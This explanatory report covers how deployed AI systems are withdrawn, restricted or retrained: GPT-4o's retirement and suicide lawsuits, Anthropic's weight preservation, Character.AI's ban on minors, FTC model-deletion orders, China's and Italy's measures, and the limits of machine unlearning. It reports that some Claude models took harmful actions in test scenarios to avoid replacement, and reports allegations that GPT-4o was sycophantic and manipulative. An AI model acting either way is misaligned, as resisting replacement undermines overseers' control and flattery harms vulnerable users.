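Michigan could attribute the surge in sepsis alerts to its patients partly because version 1 of the alarm had fixed weights. If Epic had been able to change the model during those weeks without the hospital knowing, either the patients or the model could have caused the surge. The bank's earlier tests also lose their value once the model changes, and if an answer harms someone, investigators may be unable to reproduce it.

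A deployer can protect itself to some extent by requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases in nineteen months. In October 2026 OpenAI switched the name "chat-latest" to a newer model, though it advised customers to use other models for their products. The provider may still be able to change the filters around a dated version, so the bank should keep running its fixed questions regularly. It should check its contract first, because six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses against competing products that could discourage such testing.

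Abraham and Bucknall propose different duties for different changes to a model. A large shift in ability or in what the model refuses would require new safety tests, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and any change to a filter or system prompt would go into a public log. The log would help deployers most, because they would at least know when to check the model. The other two duties would depend on test questions, and providers could tune their models to those questions.

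### The retirement of GPT-4o

The April rollback returned users to an earlier GPT-4o, which many of them loved. When OpenAI tried to remove the model altogether, they objected.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT on releasing GPT-5, then restores it for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT, except in custom chatbots on business and education plans |
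| 3 April 2026 | Those plans lose it too |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned removal from the API, the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models |

The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI (2026), they preferred its warmth and conversational style and wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. The company said it had used their comments in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

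OpenAI said it finally removed GPT-4o because those improvements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts this at roughly 800,000 people. If the percentage counts everyone on ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users.

By then OpenAI was facing lawsuits over the model. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a boy, four of whom had died by suicide. The Japanese incident log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), citing the Associated Press, reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. If they are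 right, the April rollback made the problem less severe but did not fix it.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes more suits, filed separately by eight states in October 2026 with shared lawyers and long identical passages. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced another three that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, parents in another case allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medicine before she died, a claim that no court has tested. These later suits concern ChatGPT generally, so they are weaker evidence about GPT-4o in particular.

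The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o had a reasonable case. They were adults paying for a product they found useful, and most of them had presumably come to no harm. A new model can be better on average but worse for a particular person who uses it for writing or companionship. ChatGPT moved users' existing conversations to newer models, and someone who relied on GPT-4o emotionally could be hurt by losing it with two weeks' notice.

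The case for retiring the model is that users' approval had already misled OpenAI in April. People who enjoy constant agreement will defend a model that gives it to them, even when it is harming them, so the protest in August was poor evidence that the model was safe. The users most attached to it may also have been the most exposed to harm. Nobody has published figures showing how many users it helped or hurt. Without them, the choice depends on how one weighs a modest benefit to many people against a possible death.

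On that comparison, retiring the model seems right, particularly as users could switch to newer ones, but how OpenAI did it is harder to defend. OpenAI should not have let other companies build products on GPT-4o for another eleven months if it was too dangerous for ChatGPT, and if it was safe, its remaining users deserved more than 15 days' warning. OpenAI could have closed the model to new users first and given existing users a few months' notice, with help for anyone who was struggling.

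OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. But it announced GPT-4o's January 2027 withdrawal from the API only three months ahead and gave no reason. GPT-4.1 and two smaller models got the same notice, so the reason was probably not specific to GPT-4o.

### Anthropic's promises about retired models

A company can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses heavily internally. It can therefore bring a model back if retiring it was a mistake, and researchers or investigators may still be able to examine the retired model.

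Anthropic gave four reasons for the policy. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other option, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make this less likely. The fourth reason, which Anthropic considers the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

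Before retiring a model, Anthropic will also interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about retirement but included a request for more support for users, and Anthropic then published a support page. The company accepts that such answers depend on the context and on how the model interprets the interview, so they are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything.

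Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. Paying users can still choose it, and others can apply for access through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

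In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's commitments as going beyond anything at other laboratories, but wanted more done to preserve access. Storing the weights does little for users attached to a model they can no longer use. If a model is harmful, however, continued access is the problem, and the provider may not be the only company offering it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's hosting service still listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

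### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI chose to restrict its product to adults instead of withdrawing it. Its app lets people talk to artificial characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, which she blamed on long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. The company later settled. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the wave of lawsuits that followed Garcia's, several of them over the deaths of minors.

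In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, which regulates such chatbots.

On 29 October Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to the lawsuits and regulatory pressure. Until the ban took effect, teenagers could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower gradually. They kept their accounts, and the company was developing other features for them, such as making videos and stories with characters.

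In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That concern is a good reason to restrict open-ended chat rather than add another filter. A filter can block a sexual or violent message, but it does little to protect a lonely 14-year-old who spends every evening with a character that is always available, because the harm may come from the relationship as a whole even if each message is unobjectionable.

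Fewer than 10% of the company's roughly 20 million monthly users had reported being under 18, which made the ban much easier to adopt than it would have been for a company with mostly teenage users.

### What California requires

Under Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services. In effect, a company without a protocol must switch its chatbot off. A chatbot must also identify itself as artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The law does not require companies to ban minors.

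If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

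The word "knows" is the weak point, because a company that avoids learning its users' ages has fewer duties than one that checks carefully. The annual figures will also be hard to interpret, since a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing it. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that California and New York both enacted further child-safety laws on AI in October 2026.

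### How Character.AI checks ages

A ban on minors works only if the company can identify them. Techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge, says Character.AI built a model that estimates a user's age from the characters they choose to talk to, combined with other data. The company also uses outside services such as Persona. If these are not enough, it may ask for a face scan or a government identity document, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

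Even a fairly accurate age model would make many mistakes with this many users. Suppose 2 million of the 20 million users are minors, and the model detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults, who would make up a third of everyone flagged. Those adults would have to hand over a photograph or a document to keep using the app. Character.AI could reduce their number by raising the model's threshold for flagging users, but it would miss more minors.

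The age model can also become less accurate over time. Teenagers who learn that chatting with certain characters identifies them as minors can switch to others, and Character.AI would then have to retrain the model on data from users whose ages it had confirmed by other means.

### Did the ban protect teenagers?

Nobody has shown that it did. A proper test would measure, for example with test accounts, how many minors still get into open-ended chats, as well as what the excluded teenagers do instead. Some may have turned to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. OpenAI has introduced age prediction in most markets, but the eight states that sued it in October 2026 allege that ChatGPT coached minors towards self-harm.

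State officials were still dissatisfied with Character.AI almost a year after the ban. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and two days later the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any sale. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these include effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as doctors, therapists or lawyers. The filing cites 2.1 million US accounts whose owners had declared themselves under 18, and the states suspect that the company recorded other children as adults. Their suspicion is a reason to doubt the age checks, but it does not show how many children got past them.

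The ban probably did not bankrupt the company, because it affected only about a tenth of users. Court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) list high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and dealings with regulators as causes. Koebler (2026) also cites heavy cash losses in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

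Some critics think bans on minors are the wrong remedy. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that blanket bans and age verification failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This is persuasive for a homework assistant, but less so for an app mainly meant for open-ended companionship, whose useful and risky parts are hard to separate. Parental controls also depend on parents knowing about the app.

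A ban on minors leaves adults unprotected, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted. Six of the seven people in the November 2025 suits against OpenAI were adults. Age is a convenient cutoff because the law already uses it, but a vulnerable 19-year-old may be in more danger than a contented 16-year-old. To protect adults, Character.AI would need to watch for signs of distress in them too and be ready to limit their use.

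The company also adopted the ban voluntarily, so a buyer could lift it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) uses Character.AI to argue that legal duties should replace voluntary commitments. The attorneys general have reserved the right to oppose a sale that does not meet their conditions. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) warns that if no buyer offers a plan to keep the app running, the company will wind it down and adults will lose their characters too.

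## Orders to delete, correct or retrain a model

Character.AI adopted its ban on minors voluntarily, but regulators in several countries have ordered changes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models built on data they had no right to use. China's rules list further training as a way to correct a model. In 2023, Italy forced ChatGPT offline in the country until OpenAI met a list of conditions.

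### Giving up the model along with the data

In the United States, lawyers call an order to delete a trained model algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement normally means giving up profits made through wrongdoing, and here the profit is the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* traces the remedy to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data.

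The first well-known case about an ordinary consumer product was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that, except in three US states and the European Union, the company switched on face recognition automatically and gave users no way to turn it off. Everalbum had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Under the 2021 settlement, it had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement by Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Chopra added that the agency had previously let offenders keep such technology.

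In 2022 the FTC alleged that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their information without their parents' permission. The companies agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

*Position* (2026), a paper on unlawfully acquired training data, argues that deletion orders should cover the model as well as the data, because deleting the data alone gives companies little incentive to license it. Suppose a company could license a set of photos for $10 million or simply take them, and regulators catch one offender in four. If an offender only has to delete the photos after training, taking them costs almost nothing. If it also loses a model worth $50 million, the expected loss is $12.5 million and the licence is cheaper. The paper adds that, after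 training, the data's influence is spread throughout a large model's parameters, so deleting the files leaves the model unchanged.

Deletion is hard to scale to the offence. A company loses the whole model whether the improper photos made up all of its training data or one part in a thousand, and customers who did nothing wrong lose it too. A large payment can also deter violations. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the downloaded files, but the settlement did not require it to delete or retrain its models. Deletion matters most when the regulator cannot impose a fine, as is often true of the FTC when a company first breaks the law.

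### Rite Aid's false matches

The cases against Everalbum and WW were mainly about how they obtained data, while the case against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, was about how its system affected people. The law firm Mintz (2024) quotes the central charge, that Rite Aid used facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to address the risk of false matches.

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. Employees uploaded pictures of people they suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing to a shared watchlist, which grew to tens of thousands of images. Many were blurry stills from security cameras or phones. When a customer's face seemed to match one, staff got an alert on a company phone. The most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

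A long watchlist produces false matches even when each comparison is very reliable. Suppose the software compares every visitor with 20,000 images and makes a mistake once in 10 million comparisons. It will wrongly flag one visitor in 500, or two people a day in a shop with 1,000 daily visitors. Doubling the length of the list would double the number of errors. According to the FTC, Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

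In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. During one five-day period, a single image set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle. Another image, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of Rite Aid's total in those weeks. About 99% of that image's alerts came from around Los Angeles. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the image. Some of the people pictured may have travelled that far, but Rite Aid could have found the implausible matches by checking the distances between stores.

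The errors affected some groups more than others. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Alerts were more likely to have low confidence scores in mainly Black or Asian areas and for watchlist entries with typically feminine names, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. In one incident, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked the woman to leave before they noticed the mismatch.

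These figures are not an error rate, because Rite Aid never measured one. It did not test the software before using it, ask either of its two vendors for test results, or track errors during its pilot. One vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid's later software let staff mark an alert as a bad match, but they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. Customers whom Rite Aid wrongly threw out were unlikely to report the errors, because the company had told employees not to reveal that the system existed.

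Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations when it settled. The company said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that the pilot had ended more than three years earlier, The Record reported.

### The ban and the conditions for any later system

The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, dated 5 March 2024, barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. Within 45 days, the company had to destroy the photos and videos from its old system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and swear that it had done so. Within 60 days, it had to identify everyone else who had received this material and tell them to delete it.

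The order did not require Rite Aid to contact government bodies, so police forces could keep any pictures it had sent them. A vendor could also keep selling matching software it had trained on other people's faces, because that model did not derive from Rite Aid's photos. The deletion protected the people on the watchlist but did little for customers of another shop that used the same software equally badly.

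The order's other provisions address that second problem, but only for Rite Aid. For 20 years, they apply to any automated security system that uses customers' faces, voices, movements or other physical traits, once the ban no longer prohibits it.

| When | What Rite Aid would have to do |
|---|---|
| Before first use | Test the system on consenting people in realistic conditions; measure its errors, including differences by race, sex, age and disability; assess the risks in writing |
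| At each alert | Record any finding that the alert was wrong and what staff did about it |
| Every month | Review the watchlist and remove images linked to two or more errors |
| Every year | Repeat the tests and the assessment, train staff again and report to the board |
| After a complaint | Acknowledge it within 7 days and answer within another 30 |

Rite Aid would have to shut the system down, or not start it, if it lacked sound scientific evidence that the system's outputs were likely to be accurate. It would have to do the same if it had reason to believe errors could cause people substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe distress, and changes to the programme had not substantially removed the risk in good time.

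The first condition is more demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the company. NIST's voluntary framework recommends being able to deactivate a system that performs badly, but Rite Aid would have to deactivate one that lacked evidence of performing well. Its old system would not have met this condition even on the first day. In effect, the condition gives the system an expiry date like the one suggested for the sepsis alarm.

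The order sets no maximum error rate, but it counts an alert as an output, so on a natural reading most alerts must be right. That standard is sensible for accusing people of theft but would be a poor one for medicine, where a hospital might reasonably accept a sepsis alarm that is usually wrong if it saved enough lives.

*Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025) reports that the chain closed its last 89 stores in October 2025. The ban still had more than three years to run, so nobody will find out how well the programme works.

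### The FTC's retreat from deletion

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had broken its privacy policy by giving another company access to nearly three million users' photos, without restricting how the company could use them, and had then tried to conceal it. The settlement forbids OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices but does not require payment or deletion.

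On the day the settlement came out, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures", but said all options remained on the table. Hughes and Whitford (2026) point out in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

Clarifai, the company that received the OkCupid photos, deleted them although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It had asked for the photos in 2014 to train facial recognition. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and told Representative Lori Trahan's office on 16 April that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had no power to fine OkCupid for the violations in this case.

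Clarifai had the photos for almost twelve years and did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so nobody can tell whether it gave up a valuable product or some old files. Defenders of the settlement could still say that Clarifai deleted the models without being ordered to. A clause like Rite Aid's would at least have made OkCupid ask for written confirmation, and a sworn statement from Clarifai would have been better.

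In December 2025 the agency's two commissioners also voted to set aside an earlier AI order, a settlement with Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. They did so partly because it conflicted with the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Mintz (2026). The order was not about deleting a model, but the vote shows that a change of policy can end a company's duties under a settlement. States may face resistance too. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) traces the proposal to an executive order about state laws that require changes to what models produce. A state that told a company to retrain a model for fairer results might have to show that it was not making the model less truthful.

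### China's rule on corrective training

China regulates model output more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The government had published a stricter draft that April.

| | Draft, Article 15 | Final text, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Content that breaks the Measures, which the provider finds or users report | Illegal content that the provider discovers |
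| First step | Filtering or similar measures | Promptly stop generating and transmitting the content, and delete it |
| Correction | Prevent a recurrence within three months, by further training or similar means | Correct the problem by further training or similar means, with no deadline |
| Report to the authorities | Not mentioned in the article | Required |

Three months was long enough for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on chosen examples and can take days. But the draft also called for the training to prevent the content from coming back, and no provider could promise that about a model that writes a different answer each time. The final text drops both the deadline and the provision on preventing recurrence. Whether training is compulsory is also open to dispute, since the final text mentions it as one example of a suitable measure.

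There is little evidence that anyone has enforced the retraining requirement. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing site that had produced banned content, and suspended its text generator for 15 days. The order covered content checks and management but did not specify any retraining. In the first stage of a national campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. Those totals don't show whether any provider changed a model's parameters.

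Chinese providers may have little reason to retrain their models. A 2024 technical document for them sets a target of refusing at least 95% of a sample of questions that a model should not answer, and providers can meet it with a filter, without any training. They surely train their models to avoid forbidden subjects, but they would probably do so even without Article 14, because a model that breaks the rules may not get permission to launch.

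### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced inaccurate statements about people. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy.

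On 11 April the authority listed its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about its training data and base the training on consent or "legitimate interest", a ground in EU law that requires a company to weigh its own needs against people's rights. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask users' ages immediately and plan a proper age check for later.

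ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. The block showed that a national regulator could get changes quickly from a foreign provider, and people outside Italy got some of the new controls too. But none of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model, which the authority suspected had been trained unlawfully. Italians got the same model back with better notices. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI said it would appeal.

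A block works only on a hosted service. In January 2025 the same authority restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had also released its models for download, and downloaded copies kept working.

### When does unlawful training taint a model?

The Italian case did not settle whether a model remains unlawful if its provider broke the law in training it. The Irish regulator put that question to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and the Board answered in Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024.

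Breaking data protection law when training a model can make its later use unlawful, depending on who uses the model and whether personal data can still be extracted from it. If the company that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, the authority must judge case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If a different company deploys the model, that company should have suitably checked how the provider trained it. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, cannot just assume that the vendor obeyed the law, though the Board expects less checking when the risks are lower. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful.

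A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting a person's data from it, or of getting that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone would be reasonably likely to use. A provider therefore has a strong reason to test whether its model has memorised people's details, but also a reason not to test too thoroughly, because finding such details could undermine its claim that the model is anonymous.

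The Board confirmed that authorities can order a company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. Authorities must keep the order proportionate and can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. This gives them more graduated options than the FTC's orders against Everalbum and WW.

Courts have since disagreed about whether a model can be a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as copying them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that an image model made by Stability AI was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used in training. Both cases concerned copyright, but an authority seeking to order the deletion of a model would face the same argument about what the parameters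 contain. Also in November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing legitimate interest into data protection law as a possible legal basis for developing AI, which would make training easier to justify. Its guidance on older general-purpose models does not require retraining where that would be disproportionate.

### What retraining costs

Full retraining is the most dependable way to remove data from a model without giving up the model. The provider removes the unlawful data from the training set and trains the model again from scratch. This may take days and cost little for a face matcher or a credit model, but it can be very expensive for a large language model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4, and projects that the largest training runs will cost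 more than a billion dollars by 2027. DeepSeek reported a much lower computing cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model, but this covered only the final run, not earlier experiments.

No provider would pay that for each erasure request, so a provider would have to handle requests in batches, perhaps when it next trained a new model. It would also have to find the data, and *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that it is often hard to pinpoint which training data to remove. For example, one person's address may appear on hundreds of web pages, of which the provider may know only three.

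A provider can make later deletions cheaper by planning for them. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes splitting the training data into parts, training a smaller model on each and averaging their answers. To remove some data, the provider drops the model that learned from it, or retrains only that one. With 20 parts, deleting one person's record affects a twentieth of the system. But if 100 people with records in random parts ask for deletion, the expected number of parts affected is

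20 × (1 − (19/20)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 19.9

so the provider has to retrain practically everything. The method works far better when doubtful data sits together. Had Clarifai kept the OkCupid photos in a part of their own, it could have dropped one small model and kept the rest. The price is that each small model learns from less data, which usually makes it less capable, and providers of large language models have mostly not been willing to pay it.

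### What machine unlearning achieves

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. A common method trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text, while training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning* presents this as a viable alternative to destroying a model like WW's. For simple models, such as those that add up weighted inputs, researchers can sometimes prove that the result is almost the same as a model trained without the data, but they have no comparable proof for large language models.

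Experiments on language models suggest that unlearning often hides information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested what happens when models are quantised after unlearning, meaning that each parameter is stored less precisely to save memory. Models treated with unlearning methods that also tried to preserve general ability retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after it. This is probably because unlearning had changed the parameters only slightly, so rounding erased many of the changes. Users routinely quantise downloaded models without intending to recover deleted information.

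Deeb and Roger used a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on unrelated facts from the same set. If the information had been removed, retraining on the first group should not have helped with the second. Yet the models recovered up to 88% of their original accuracy.

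These results matter less for a hosted model, since outsiders cannot quantise or retrain it, and a provider might reasonably use unlearning to make it less likely to reveal someone's address. For a model that anyone can download, they are a nearly decisive reason not to rely on current unlearning methods. Newer methods may do better, but a regulator should ask for results from tests like these two before accepting them in place of retraining.

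Even perfect removal of the data may not achieve what the regulator wants. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes a person's legal right to have data deleted from the expectation that deletion will stop the model from reproducing private information. A model that was never trained on an article about someone may still produce the same claim from another source, or make up something similar.

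Regulators would also struggle to verify compliance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both disgorgement and unlearning as unsolved problems. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a paper on auditing unlearning, cites an earlier paper, *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile*, which found that a dishonest provider could pass the usual checks while still benefiting from the data. The FTC relied on a sworn statement from Rite Aid, and for now a statement backed by penalties for perjury may be more useful than a technical test. A company can also more easily swear truthfully that it has deleted a file than that it has removed the file's influence on a model.

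### Why a filter does not carry out the order

A provider that cannot afford retraining will be tempted to filter the model's output instead. Filtering leaves the parameters unchanged, so it does not comply with an order to delete a model or remove data from it. A filter can also block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-response when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The block stopped the false claim, but it also kept ChatGPT from giving true information about him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

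Filters are still useful as a first step, and under China's final rules stopping the illegal content comes before correcting the model. A regulator that accepts a temporary filter should set a deadline for the permanent repair, as the Chinese draft did, and require the provider to keep others from getting the unfiltered model until the repair is made.

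## US federal agencies: meet the minimum practices or stop using the system

Regulators issued the orders against Rite Aid and OpenAI after something had gone wrong, but US federal agencies are subject to a general rule that applies in advance. An agency that uses AI for decisions with serious effects on people must follow a list of minimum practices or stop using the system, regardless of who built it.

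The rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB issued the first version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), in March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, and could request one extension of up to a year. When a commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI, OMB (2024) cited the AI in Government Act.

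In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced this memorandum with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum still required agencies to meet the minimum practices or stop using the system, but gave them another 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply. It dropped the 2024 requirements that agencies tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and let people choose a human alternative where practicable.

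### Which systems the rule covers

M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Having a person sign off on the decision does not exempt the system. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used to diagnose patients, identify criminal suspects, decide who gets benefits or screen job applicants. An agency official can rebut this presumption in writing.

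| Minimum practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks; if the vendor withholds the model, test it by sending queries |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; get a review from someone in the agency who did not develop the system; have a named person sign to accept the risk |
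| Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically for harm, security problems and loss of performance |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | Assign people to intervene and answer for results, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment where appropriate, and use what they say |

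Agencies must design their monitoring to detect changes in the system, its data or the context of its use, which covers both drift and updates a vendor makes without notice. But OMB sets no error rate that would count as failure, and it replaced its 2024 requirement of at least one human review a year with "periodic" review.

An agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. It must also have a plan for suspending a system that performs poorly, and must stop using one whose risks it cannot properly reduce. The duty to discontinue applies to the AI function, so an agency could, for example, switch off a fraud score in its claims software and keep using the rest.

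This rule puts the burden of proof on the deployer, as the Rite Aid order does. An agency may therefore have to stop using a useful system because its paperwork is incomplete. To avoid that, the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Pilot projects of "limited scale and duration" are exempt, but OMB gives no figure for either limit.

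The rule also has large gaps in coverage. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices, and the memorandum excludes AI that forms part of a national security system. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit cannot rely on it alone to challenge the agency in court. Enforcement depends mostly on OMB and on people who read the inventories of AI uses that most agencies must publish.

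### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Some agencies stopped using systems. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes answers and published inventories from the 28 agencies FedScoop contacted. The Department of Labor had paused or ended every use that did not meet the minimum practices, and NASA had removed some. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and kept 90 in service. The State Department retired one pilot use.

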